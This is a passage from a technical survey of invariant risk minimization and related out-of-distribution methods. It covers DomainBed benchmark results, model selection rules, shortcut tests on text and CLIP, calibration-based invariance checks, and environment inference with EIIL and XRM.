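where ℓ is the loss on one example. J_e is an average over examples, just as the risk is, so mixtures with negative weights can extrapolate it in the same way. One version of the method penalizes the worst such mixture. The other penalizes the sum of the J_e plus a multiple of their variance.

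Squaring first also prevents positive and negative derivatives from cancelling, which is how the false solution in the two-bit problem passes. But when labels are noisy, J_e is positive even for the right predictor. In the regression example, the two values of J_e are 400 and 1,600 for "predict X1", and about 73 and 148 for the ERM rule. The new penalty is therefore lower for the spurious rule, and only "always 0" brings it to zero.

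Yoshida and Slavakis tested the method on a regression problem with five causes and five effects of the target, where the noise in the target stays the same. They measured the mean squared error of the weights on the causes, which is 1 for a model that ignores the causes. With two moderately different environments, the worst-mixture version reduced this error from 0.80 under IRMv1 to 0.22. When the environments were more alike, it reduced the error only from 1.42 to 1.01, no better than ignoring the causes.

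They then trained an image network with 11.7 million parameters on four data sets. Colored FashionMNIST replaces the digits with clothing, PACS contains pictures in four styles, and VLCS combines photographs from four collections.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% | 48.4% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% | 68.2% |
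| Extrapolation, variance | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% | 69.3% |
| Extrapolation, worst mixture | 66.8% | 73.5% | 72.7% | 59.0% | 68.0% |

The variance version gains 1.1 points over IRMv1 on average, nearly all of it from Colored MNIST. Model selection on both colour data sets used data from the test environment, which an actual user would not have. On PACS, where model selection used only training environments, ERM was the most accurate.

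The size of the network also affected which version worked better. With a network of about 300,000 parameters on Colored MNIST, the worst-mixture version reached 67.0% and the variance version 65.9%. With the larger network, the variance version did better. Yoshida and Slavakis suggest that the largest penalty shifts abruptly from one environment to another during training, and that these shifts disturb a large network more than a small one.

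## Tests against ordinary training: DomainBed and after

The researchers who proposed each method ran most of the comparisons described so far, and several used test data to choose their settings. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, built DomainBed to give every method the same data, networks and amount of tuning. Under these conditions, no method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point. Researchers in invariant learning have since had to explain this result or try to overturn it.

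### How DomainBed compares methods

The first version of DomainBed covered nine methods, including ERM, IRM and CORAL, and seven image data sets. Four of these data sets appeared earlier: Colored MNIST, PACS, VLCS and Terra Incognita, whose environments are cameras in different places. The other three are a version of MNIST with rotated digits, Office-Home and DomainNet. Like PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet show the same kinds of object in different styles, such as photographs and drawings.

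Each environment serves in turn as the unseen test environment, while the method trains on the others. Every method gets 20 random choices of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, which took 45,900 trained networks. They compared three rules for choosing among the 20 models:

- **Training-environment validation** holds back a fifth of the data from each training environment and picks the model with the highest accuracy on these data combined.
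- **Leaving one environment out** trains with each training environment held out in turn, picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out environments, and then retrains on all of them.
- **Test-environment validation**, the "oracle", picks the model with the highest accuracy on data from the test environment. Each method may check only the final version of each of its 20 models.

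Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard the oracle as a valid way to compare methods, because a real user has no data from the test environment. They also argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. Any such rule assumes something about how the test environment resembles the training environments, and the method was supposed to supply that assumption.

In the regression example, the choice of the IRMv1 penalty weight λ depends heavily on the selection rule. Training-environment validation always selects λ = 0, which is ERM, because the risk on the training environments rises with λ. Leaving one environment out gives no basis for choosing λ. Only one environment remains for training, and its least-squares solution has both the lowest risk and no penalty, so every λ gives the same predictor. The oracle can choose well. If the test environment holds X2 at 10, for example, the test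 risk is about 107 at λ = 0 and about 10 at λ = 1,000,000, so the oracle picks the larger weight. But this requires data from the test intervention, and the method was meant to work without such data.

### The first results

The same pattern appears in DomainBed's scores. The table gives average accuracy over all seven data sets and accuracy on Colored MNIST alone.

| Selection rule | ERM, all | IRM, all | CORAL, all | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
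|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One environment left out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 63.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.1% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

(The Colored MNIST scores average over three test environments, so they are not comparable with those of the original experiment.)

On Colored MNIST, IRM is nearly 12 points better than ERM with oracle model selection, but no better when models are selected by their accuracy on the training environments. Some of the 20 IRM models had therefore learned to rely less on colour, but their accuracy on the training environments did not show which ones.

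The differences between the overall averages are small. Under the first rule, CORAL leads ERM by 0.2 ± 0.2 points and IRM trails ERM by 1.0 ± 0.4 points, where the uncertainties are calculated from the published standard errors, assuming that errors on different data sets are independent. DomainNet accounts for more than four-fifths of IRM's deficit. IRM's slight lead under the oracle comes entirely from Colored MNIST, and on the other six data sets it trails ERM by 1.8 points.

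ERM beat the best published results for any method, reaching 85.7% on PACS and 67.5% on Office-Home, compared with 84.5% and 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which randomly crops, flips and recolours the training pictures. They note that the same techniques might also have improved the older methods. Random recolouring makes a network less likely to rely on colour, so augmentation may have removed by hand some of the features that an invariance penalty is supposed to remove.

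### V-REx, Fish and Fishr

The first version of DomainBed did not include V-REx or the gradient methods. Ramé and colleagues later published scores for all of them, using the oracle selection rule. The standard errors below again assume independent errors and are rough because each is based on three repetitions.

| Method | All seven data sets | Standard error | Without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
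| ERM | 68.7% | 0.1 | 70.5% |
| IRM | 66.9% | 0.9 | 66.7% |
| V-REx | 68.2% | 0.6 | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 69.2% | 0.1 | 71.0% |
| AND-mask | 67.5% | 0.1 | 69.0% |
| Fish | 69.1% | 0.5 | 70.3% |
| Fishr | 70.8% | 0.2 | 71.1% |

Fishr's gain of 2.1 points over ERM is much larger than the spread between runs, but about three-quarters of it comes from Colored MNIST. Without that data set, the gain is 0.6 points, and Fishr and CORAL are nearly tied. Fish's lead of 0.4 points over ERM is within its standard error. V-REx and IRM fall behind ERM mostly on DomainNet, which has 345 classes. They scored 30.1% and 28.0% there, compared with 41.3% for ERM, and their results varied by several points between repetitions.

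These are oracle scores, and the advantage shrinks when models are selected without test data, with Fish and Fishr both half a point ahead of ERM.

### Shifts in style and shifts in correlation

Ramé and colleagues explain much of this record by distinguishing two kinds of shift. In a *diversity shift*, the test environment contains a new kind of input, such as sketches after training on photographs. In a *correlation shift*, the kind of input is familiar, but the relation between a feature and the label changes, as it does for colour in Colored MNIST. DomainBed's other data sets mostly have diversity shifts.

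IRM was designed for correlation shifts, where discarding a feature helps if its relation to the label later weakens or reverses. There is no particular reason to expect a new drawing style to reverse such a relation. A network might fail on sketches because it never learned to recognize an outline, and removing features will not fix that. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to classify cartoons, when collecting a few labelled cartoons would be easier. They suggest medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

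DomainBed's results are therefore good evidence that IRM is not a general improvement on ERM for new image styles. They are much weaker evidence about reversed correlations, which appear in only one of the benchmark's seven data sets.

IRM has an advantage only when ERM depends on a correlation that varies between environments. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, tested this on several data sets and averaged accuracy over a range of test environments. On images in which they had paired objects with colours, ERM averaged 41.1% and IRMv1 64.4%. On photographs of celebrities, in which they had made hair colour predictive of smiling, ERM averaged 72.4% and IRMv1 72.5%. ERM's accuracy varied between test environments by 86 points for the coloured objects but only 11 points for the faces. ERM had evidently made little use of hair colour, so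 IRM had little to correct.

### Batch size and the choice of test environment

Zhang and colleagues also found two problems with the usual experiments on Colored MNIST. The first is that nearly all previous work had followed the original program, which uses all 50,000 training images as a single batch at every step. Without the randomness of smaller batches, a network can get stuck in a poor solution. Zhang and colleagues retrained seven versions of IRM with batches of 1,024 images and tested them in 19 environments, in which the colour disagreed with the label between 5% and 95% of the time. The table shows four of the methods. The "gap" is the difference between a method's accuracy in its best and worst environments.

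| Method | Full batch, average | Full batch, gap | Small batch, average | Small batch, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 3.4 | 68.3% | 2.0 |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 3.8 | 68.4% | 1.7 |
| IRM game | 65.7% | 8.8 | 67.7% | 1.7 |
| Fishr | 67.5% | 4.4 | 68.7% | 2.1 |

Small batches helped every method and reduced the differences between them. The averages of the seven versions spanned 2.5 points with full batches and 1.1 with small batches. Some published rankings may therefore reflect how much full-batch training hurts each method.

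This is compatible with the earlier point that small batches inflate the IRMv1 penalty, because the inflation is slight here. With 500 images from each environment, sampling noise adds about 0.0005 to the squared derivative for the digit-only classifier, while the true value for the colour-only classifier is 0.0076.

The second problem is testing in only one environment, where the colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time. The IRM game did best in that environment, followed by Fishr and then IRMv1, but the order was reversed in environments where the colour disagreed with the label less than 40% of the time.

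A reversed test environment gives a higher score to a model that has overcorrected, as one version of Fishr seems to have done. Suppose a rule follows the digit in 80% of cases and predicts the opposite of what the colour indicates in the other 20%. It is 78% accurate in the usual test environment, better than the 75% of a rule that ignores colour, but only 62% accurate where the colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time. Reporting the average accuracy over environments and the gap between them makes such a rule detectable. ERM had an average of 49% and a gap of 91 points, close to the 50% and 90 points of a rule based on colour alone.

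### Natural language inference

Text provides another test, because people can often name the shortcut a language model has learned. In natural language inference, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Many standard examples contain clues that make this too easy. For instance, a negation in the second sentence (the "hypothesis") often signals a contradiction, and many shared words often signal entailment.

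Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, tested IRM in three steps, moving from artificial to natural shortcuts. In a toy problem with one-letter sentences, ERM's accuracy fell from 85% in training to 0% when the shortcut was reversed, while IRM reached 100%.

They then added artificial markers to SNLI, a large set of real sentence pairs, and trained BERT, a pretrained language model. The markers agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. On test data where the markers were always wrong, ERM reached 79.2% accuracy and IRM 83.5%, compared with 88.9% for a model trained without markers. IRM thus recovered less than half of the accuracy that ERM lost because of the markers.

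The markers were less useful to ERM than in the toy problem, because the sentences alone allowed about 90% accuracy, while the markers were right only 80% of the time on average. Colored MNIST and the toy problem both add label noise to make the shortcut the better predictor.

For natural shortcuts, the researchers had to construct the environments. They trained a second model on only the shortcut, such as the hypothesis without the first sentence. An example is "aligned" if this model confidently gets it right and "misaligned" if it confidently gets it wrong. Mixing the two groups in different proportions again produced environments with shortcut strengths of 70% and 90%. The table gives accuracy for the hypothesis shortcut and F1 scores, which balance false positives against misses, for word overlap.

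| Shortcut and method | Unbiased examples | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis, ERM | 84.5 | 97.4 | 62.6 ± 1.2 |
| Hypothesis, IRM | 82.6 | 91.4 | 65.1 ± 2.3 |
| Word overlap, ERM | 85.2 | 96.7 | 62.7 ± 2.0 |
| Word overlap, IRM | 83.8 | 95.4 | 64.1 ± 3.9 |

IRM gained 2.5 and 1.5 points on the misaligned examples, about as much as results varied between runs, and lost between one and two points on unbiased ones. It did no better than ERM on one outside test set designed to expose shortcuts, and worse on another. Dranker and colleagues found that IRM needed a large training set and a strong shortcut that was present in most examples. With less data, accuracy in some runs fell almost to chance.

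### The 2026 tests on text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, the study of text classifiers mentioned earlier, reports much larger gains. It compares three ways in which a shortcut can arise:

- **The label produces it.** The researchers inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout each text, chosen to agree with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.
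- **A hidden cause produces both.** A hidden variable influences the label and also determines the inserted word, with an error rate of 1% in one environment and 10% in the other.
- **Selection produces it.** The researchers inserted nothing and instead chose which texts to keep, so that romances had long plot descriptions and thrillers short ones, for example.

The test data reverse each shortcut completely. The tasks are to tell helpful from unhelpful book reviews, sort news into four topics, and tell romances from thrillers. Each cell gives test accuracy for ERM, then IRM.

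| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine cases. The results for hidden causes are less reliable because they conflict with the paper's own search for a penalty weight. In that search, ERM had higher out-of-distribution accuracy for hidden causes on every data set and at every level of label noise.

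Label noise is one of several design features that help explain why these gains are so much larger than those of Dranker and colleagues. In the experiments with label-produced shortcuts, the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels, which made the text less predictive of the label. On news topics with no flipped labels, the same search gave ERM 80.7% and IRM 73.3% at the penalty weight used in the main experiments. With 25% of the labels flipped, ERM fell to 30.9% while IRM rose to 80.5%. IRM's advantage thus depended on the shortcut being more useful than the text.

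The trained models also differed in size. The researchers froze DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and trained only a linear classifier on its 768 features, whereas Dranker and colleagues trained all of BERT. The linear classifier cannot memorize tens of thousands of noisy labels, so it avoids the perfect fit that makes invariance penalties ineffective in large networks.

The selection rule matters here too. The researchers chose the penalty weight by accuracy on the reversed data, as in DomainBed's oracle selection. On held-out data like the training data, ERM was more accurate than IRM in all nine cases, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, so anyone choosing between the two by training-environment validation would have picked ERM.

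Two further experiments use less artificial shortcuts. In one, a model predicts people's professions from short biographies, in which gender is a natural clue. The researchers sampled the training data so that 99% of people in one environment and 80% in the other had the usual gender for their profession. They also flipped 25% of the training labels, and tested only on people who did not have the usual gender. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for similar professions, where the text offers fewer other clues. For attorneys and paralegals, however, accuracy rose only from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below random guessing.

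The other experiment put actors' names into film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. When the names were misleading, accuracy was 57.4% with ERM and 67.1% with IRM at a penalty weight of 100. On unaltered reviews, IRM was about four points worse. It also overcorrected for positive reviews, where inserting the misleading name raised accuracy by five points. A penalty weight of 10 gave the best overall accuracy, 74.5% against 73.9% for ERM, but left most of the dependence on the names. The biography experiment used a weight of 1,000, so the weight that works for one shortcut is a poor guide to the weight needed for another.

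### A simpler remedy when the source is the shortcut

If the spurious feature is the environment itself, rebalancing the data may be enough. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) extend DomainBed to text classification and to what they call provenance shift, in which the relation between a text's source and its label changes. Suppose two hospitals supply notes for a system that detects mentions of drug abuse, and one has deliberately collected notes from high-risk patients. A model can recognize that hospital by its abbreviations and use this as evidence of drug abuse. It will then raise too many false alarms once the hospital sends notes from all its patients.

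The toolkit varies the strength of this relation in the training and test data and includes 19 methods, among them IRM, CORAL and Fish. Tan and colleagues report that ERM and oracle selection both fail under such shifts, and that removing the link between source and label from the training data remains a strong baseline. If 800 of 1,000 notes from one hospital are positive and 200 of 1,000 from the other, one can keep 200 positive and 200 negative notes from each. This makes the label independent of the hospital but discards 1,200 of the 2,000 notes.

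This remedy would do nothing for Colored MNIST, where the labels are already balanced in every environment and the shortcut is colour, whose correlation with the label varies between environments. One would have to balance colour against label instead, which requires knowing that colour is the problem. IRM needs only the division into environments for training, but choosing its penalty weight requires further information.

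### Large pretrained models and CLIP

Most of the networks in these tests are small by current standards. Larger models trained on far more varied data might not need an invariance penalty, because their training data include cows on beaches as well as on grass. The usual example is CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text, trained to give matching pictures and captions similar features and other pairs different ones. It can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel". It often works well on kinds of pictures that ordinary classifiers handle poorly.

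Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning*, prove that a modified form of CLIP's training objective is equivalent to the exact IRM problem. They divide the words of a caption into those that name the class, such as "cow", and those that describe the environment, such as "on grass". The modified objective trains CLIP to match each picture to its full caption, as usual, and also to the caption with the environment words removed.

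The theorem does not establish that ordinary CLIP is invariant. It assumes that the factors shared by a picture and its caption split cleanly into a class part and an environment part, and it builds on a result about CLIP's training that assumes unlimited data. These assumptions matter because deleting "on grass" from captions does not change how often cows stand on grass in the pictures, so grass remains a useful clue for matching a picture to the word "cow". The clue fails for the cow on a beach, so a perfect match between all pictures and captions would rule it out, but training on finite data reaches only an approximate match.

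Chen and colleagues use the theorem to design an additional training stage for an existing CLIP model. They compile lists of class words and environment words from a large collection of captioned pictures, remove the environment words, and swap captions between pictures of the same class. They report that the resulting model, CLIP-IRM, generalizes better than CLIP to unfamiliar environments. The lists replace IRM's division into environments, so the method can remove only the kinds of variation that captions mention.

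The work on pretrained models gives some support to the idea of invariance but does not settle whether the penalties in this field improve on ordinary fine-tuning. CLIP-IRM changes the captions instead of adding an IRMv1 penalty. The gradient mask for distilling reasoning, described earlier, got most of its gain from rewritten problems. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* used a frozen model and left full training of language models to future work. There still seems to be no comparison on current large models that uses DomainBed's equal tuning and correlations that reverse.

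## What an invariant model reveals about the bias in its data

An invariance penalty might be useful even where it does not improve accuracy. If a model trained with the penalty drops a feature that ERM uses, comparing the two models could show that the training data contain a bias, and perhaps which one. Possible measures include the gap in accuracy, the size of the penalty, the calibration of the outputs, and the effect of altering the inputs, but all of them can mislead.

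### The accuracy gap

On Colored MNIST, the IRM network's training accuracy was 16.6 points below ERM's, so it ignored something that helps predict the training labels. Only about 10 of these points are due to colour, which raises the best possible accuracy from 75% to 85%. Another 2.4 points probably come from labels that ERM memorized, and the remaining 4.2 from IRM falling short of the 75% possible from the digit alone.

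Any form of underfitting also produces a gap. In the regression example, "always 0" has twice the average risk of "predict X1", so the predictor that ignores both the cause and the effect has the largest gap.

A gap of zero does not rule out bias either. In the two-bit problem where IRMv1 fails, predictors that give colour different weights are equally accurate. The gap also cannot identify colour as the feature that the model dropped. The grayscale network identified it for Colored MNIST, but Arjovsky and colleagues knew to remove colour because they had added it themselves.

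### The size of the penalty

One could also compute the IRMv1 penalty of the ERM model. If the penalty is clearly larger than sampling error would produce, the model's confidence is wrong in at least one environment. This happens on Colored MNIST, where the ERM model relies on colour.

It can also happen without any shortcut. Suppose the images are grey, and the digit agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other because the second environment's annotators were less careful. A classifier that predicts from the digit with 75% confidence then has derivatives of −0.055 and 0.055 in the two environments. The digit therefore counts as spurious, although most people would say the problem is in the labels.

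A penalty near zero is even harder to interpret, because the false solution of the two-bit problem has one, as do a model that always outputs 0 and a regression network that fits its training data perfectly. The size of the penalty also depends on the units. Recording every variable in the regression example in millimetres instead of centimetres would multiply the penalty by 10,000 without changing any relation between the variables.

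### Calibration in every environment

Checking the outputs value by value avoids some of these problems. In an example from Wald and colleagues, a classifier assigns a 90% probability of illness to certain patients in two hospitals. If 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other, the classifier probably relies on an unstable correlation. They prove that a classifier calibrated in every environment is invariant. Conversely, a single correction to the outputs can make any invariant classifier calibrated in every environment, without raising its squared error in any of them.

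This makes calibration a good test of invariance across the training environments, but not always of bias. Wald and colleagues prove that, when the data are Gaussian and all the features are effects of the label, a linear classifier calibrated in more than 2d sufficiently varied environments must give zero weight to the d spurious features. With less variety, a biased model can also be calibrated. In the regression example, when only the variance of X1 changes, the predictor that relies mainly on X2 is calibrated in both environments.

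A model that always outputs the overall frequency of the label is also calibrated wherever that frequency holds. Wald and colleagues therefore suggest setting a minimum accuracy and choosing the model with the lowest average calibration error among those that reach it. One of their tests used a network to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Fine-tuning it for calibration in every training hospital raised its accuracy in an unseen hospital from 66.7% to 75.8%, although the accuracy before fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 14 points between runs.

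The right predictor can fail the test too. For regression, Wald and colleagues require the model to predict the variance of Y correctly as well as its mean. No model that uses only X1 can do this in the original regression example, because the noise in Y differs between environments.

A model can be invariant without being calibrated, however. A model whose probabilities are always 10 percentage points too low is invariant, because each output corresponds to the same true probability in every environment. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* therefore measures invariance by how much the calibration error varies between environments. Computing this error involves sorting the predictions into bins by confidence, taking the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging these differences, weighted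 by the number of examples in each bin.

Taking the absolute value of the calibration error hides whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The colour-only classifier on Colored MNIST is overconfident by 5 percentage points in one training environment and underconfident by 5 in the other. Its calibration error is 0.05 in both, so the variance is zero for a model that the measure should reject. The paper excludes this case by assuming that models are overconfident everywhere. It also includes the test environment when computing the variance. The colour-only classifier's error there would be 0.75, but a user without test data could not compute that figure.

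The variance of the calibration error can differ between methods with similar accuracy. The researchers stopped training early to make test accuracy similar across methods on three image data sets. IRMv1 averaged 78.1% and ERM 77.4%, but the variance was 31.1 for IRMv1 and 13.4 for ERM, so IRMv1 was less invariant by this measure. Adding an information bottleneck to IRMv1 reduced the variance to 9.4.

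### Altering and probing features

One can test whether a model uses a feature by changing that feature and comparing the model's outputs. Comparing only the predicted labels can miss the effect. In the failing two-bit problem, for example, reversing the colour changes the false solution's output but not its predicted label. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to recover the colour from the representation, gives weaker evidence because the representation can contain colour even if the final classifier ignores it.

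Both tests require a guess about the bias. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, built an audit of this kind from US census records, in which a model predicts whether someone earned more than $50,000. They sampled the records so that subgroups defined by race and sex predicted income in the training data, and reversed the relation in the test data. ERM's test accuracy was 31.1%, so it had used subgroup membership. But the audit revealed this only because the researchers had chosen race and sex in advance.

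### A different choice of environments

When a test shows that a model has dropped a feature, the reason may be the choice of environments. Suppose we swap the roles of the two bits, so that colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Exact IRM now keeps colour and discards shape, and its predictor is 0.7 times the colour bit. IRMv1 approaches the same predictor, because its extra solutions exist only if the stable bit agrees with the label more than 85.4% of the time.

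An invariant model can reveal only which relations varied between its training environments. If technicians in every training hospital mark the X-rays of seriously ill patients in the same way, IRM has no basis for discarding the mark, and the model will fail in a hospital that does not use such marks. IRM may also discard a useful feature if the feature's relation to the label varies between the training environments but will stay fixed in practice.

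### Inferring environments with EIIL

Many data sets come without a division into environments, or with one that hides the bias. Creager and colleagues' method, EIIL, looks for a division that would expose it:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, usually with ERM.
2. Keep this model fixed and give every training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments. Adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
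3. Train a new model on the inferred environments with IRM or another method that uses environments.

On Colored MNIST, the reference model relies on colour. Creager and colleagues prove that such a model violates invariance most when one environment contains the images whose colour agrees with the label and the other contains the rest. The colour-only classifier's derivatives are then −0.26 and 1.47, so its penalty is about 150 times as large as with the original environments. The digit still predicts the label 75% of the time in both environments. Giving the two environments equal weight makes colour useless even without a penalty, because colour then matches the label exactly half the time.

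IRM trained on the inferred environments reached a test accuracy of 68.4% ± 2.7, compared with 65.5% ± 2.3 with the original ones. On Waterbirds, most of the birds on unusual backgrounds ended up in the same inferred environment. Someone looking through that group could notice the backgrounds and identify a bias they hadn't suspected. Creager and colleagues mention this use but leave it for future work.

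The inferred groups depend on what the reference model has learned. When Creager and colleagues flipped fewer than 10% of the labels on Colored MNIST, ERM relied mainly on the digit, and EIIL failed. In that setting, EIIL would tend to separate images whose digit agrees with the label from mislabelled ones, and a model trained to be invariant across these groups would discard the digit. An inferred group can therefore reflect labelling errors instead of a shortcut.

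### Inferring environments with XRM

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, object that methods such as EIIL need carefully timed early stopping, which in practice requires validation data with known environments. They measure success by worst-group accuracy, which on Waterbirds is the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird type and background. EIIL reached 78.7% with such validation data but only 64.5% without them. Their own method does not need them:

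1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train one of two "twin" networks on each half.
2. During training, let each twin predict the examples that it does not train on. If it confidently predicts a different label, replace the original label with its prediction, with a probability that rises with its confidence. For two classes, this probability is 0 at 50% confidence and 0.8 at 90%.
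3. Repeat this for several settings and keep the pair of twins with the most changed labels at the end.
4. Put every example that either twin misclassifies, judged by its original label, in one environment and all the others in the second.

Changing the labels makes the twins rely more on whatever simple pattern they learned first, so examples that break this pattern end up among the mistakes. Using held-out examples matters because a network can memorize the exceptions in its own training data.

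Pezeshki and colleagues then trained models with GroupDRO, which minimizes the loss in the worst group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.1% with XRM's groups and 86.5% with human annotations. Across seven data sets, it averaged 78.1% with XRM's groups and 70.1% with human annotations, but this lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six, the average was 79.5% with XRM's groups and 80.1% with human annotations.

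XRM also exposed a bias in CIFAR-10, which has no environment labels. The planes that the twins classified correctly were mostly in blue skies, and the deer were on green landscapes, while the misclassified images had less typical backgrounds. The algorithm separated the images into groups, but a person had to look at them to recognize the pattern. Such mistakes can also come from wrong labels, and Pezeshki and colleagues note that researchers who study noisy labels treat confident mistakes on held-out examples as signs of them.

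### What pooled data cannot settle

EIIL and XRM can find a feature that fails on a minority of examples, but not whether its relation to the label is unstable. Pezeshki and colleagues cite a proof by Lin and colleagues (2022) that learning invariant predictors without environment labels is impossible in general. They illustrate it with two data sets, the original Colored MNIST and a version with the swapped roles described above:

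| | Original | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Digit agrees with label, in the two training environments | 75% and 75% | 80% and 70% |
| Colour agrees with label, in the two training environments | 80% and 90% | 85% and 85% |
| Feature reversed at test | Colour | Digit |
| Test accuracy, ERM | 37% | 85% |
| Test accuracy, XRM followed by GroupDRO | 71% | 57% |
| Best invariant classifier | 75% | 85% |

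After pooling, the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time and the colour 85% of the time in both versions. The two features' errors are independent, so the two pooled data sets have the same distribution. A method that uses only pooled data cannot distinguish the versions, so it cannot select the right feature in both.

XRM does well on the original version because it treats the feature that networks learn fastest as spurious. This is often a reasonable guess for photographs, where backgrounds are easier to learn than shapes. But because XRM assumes this from the start, its groups cannot be independent evidence that the feature is spurious.

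### Do the environments differ enough?

A bias stays hidden if the environments are too similar, even when they are known. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear model in which each spurious feature is the target multiplied by some strength, plus noise. Only these strengths can vary between environments. If they are the same everywhere, all the environments have the same distribution, and no amount of data can identify the invariant features.

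Let γ be the largest difference in strength between two environments. If the differences cover every spurious direction well enough, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k)/(mγ²),

where k of the d feature dimensions are invariant and m is the number of environments. Halving γ therefore quadruples the number of examples needed. Covering every direction takes at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions.

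Zhou and colleagues turn this into a rough diagnostic. One trains an ordinary network and computes the correlation between each feature in its second-to-last layer and the label in each environment. The diagnostic takes the difference between each feature's highest and lowest correlation across environments, then the median of these differences over all features. If the median is small, they recommend collecting more varied environments before collecting more examples.

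The comparison uses a low-diversity and a high-diversity version of each of three data sets. The Colored MNIST used here is easier than the original. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. Each cell gives the value for low diversity, then high.

| Data | Diagnostic | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.12 → 0.45 | 54% → 76% | 61% → 84% |
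| CelebA | 0.18 → 0.38 | 76% → 89% | 82% → 90% |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 → 0.42 | 68% → 84% | 74% → 86% |

Both IRM and ERM do better where the diagnostic is higher, and on CelebA and Waterbirds, IRM's lead over ERM shrinks. The high-diversity versions of these two data sets also had a weaker spurious correlation, which made the task easier for any method. The results therefore do not establish that the diagnostic predicts when IRM will help.

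A lead over ERM does not prove that IRM has identified a spurious feature. In the low-diversity version of Colored MNIST, colour had the same relation to the label in both training environments, so comparing them could not reveal that colour was spurious. IRM still beat ERM by seven points. The penalty must have helped in some other way, perhaps by limiting how closely the network fitted its training data.

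The diagnostic can also be too pessimistic. In the regression example, X1 has a correlation of 0.71 with Y in both environments, while X2 has correlations of 0.976 and 0.988. The median difference between environments is 0.006, yet two environments are enough for IRM to identify X1 with unlimited data. If the inputs are already meaningful features, their separate correlations are more informative than the median difference. In the original Colored MNIST, colour has correlations of 0.6 and 0.8 with the label, while the digit has a correlation of 0.5 in both environments, so colour is clearly the feature whose correlation changes. In a neural network, however, a single feature may mix colour and digit.

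Failing to find an invariant predictor is weak evidence that none exists. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate amount of data but no efficient algorithm can, assuming that a related search problem is hard. In their simulations, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

### A score for representations

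*CRIC* (Tang and Liu, 2024) proposes a score for how invariant a representation is, separate from its accuracy. Suppose we estimate the average outcome for each value of the representation in hospital A, then reweight A's patients to match the mix of patients in hospital B. If the representation is invariant, the reweighted average should match B's overall average outcome. CRIC sums the squared differences over all pairs of environments and divides by the same sum for the unprocessed inputs. A score of 0 is meant to indicate perfect invariance, and ERM scores 1 by definition.

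Tang and Liu acknowledge that a constant representation scores 0, so the score has to be read alongside accuracy. The score also compares only overall averages, in which positive and negative discrepancies can cancel. In the regression example, these averages are zero for X1, X2 and both together, so CRIC is zero divided by zero. The same is true of all four of Tang and Liu's synthetic tests, where they note that the true averages are zero.

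Another problem is that their method of estimating the score uses a single classifier in every environment. With enough data and correct weights, reweighting that classifier's outputs from A gives its average output in B, whether or not the model is invariant. Both sums then shrink toward zero, and their ratio reflects mostly estimation error. On US stock-market data with each year as an environment, Tang and Liu report training scores of 0.17 for IRMv1 and 0.02 for V-REx. These scores are not good evidence that V-REx learned a more invariant representation, since a model whose outputs vary less would also tend to score lower.

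### Labels and reasoning traces

In November 2026, Lopez-Paz described the evidence that IRM is better than ERM as limited. He attributed part of the difficulty to labels, which contain too little information to determine the mechanism a model should learn. A model's output doesn't show which mechanism it learned either, because a classifier may output "waterbird" based on the bird or only on the water.

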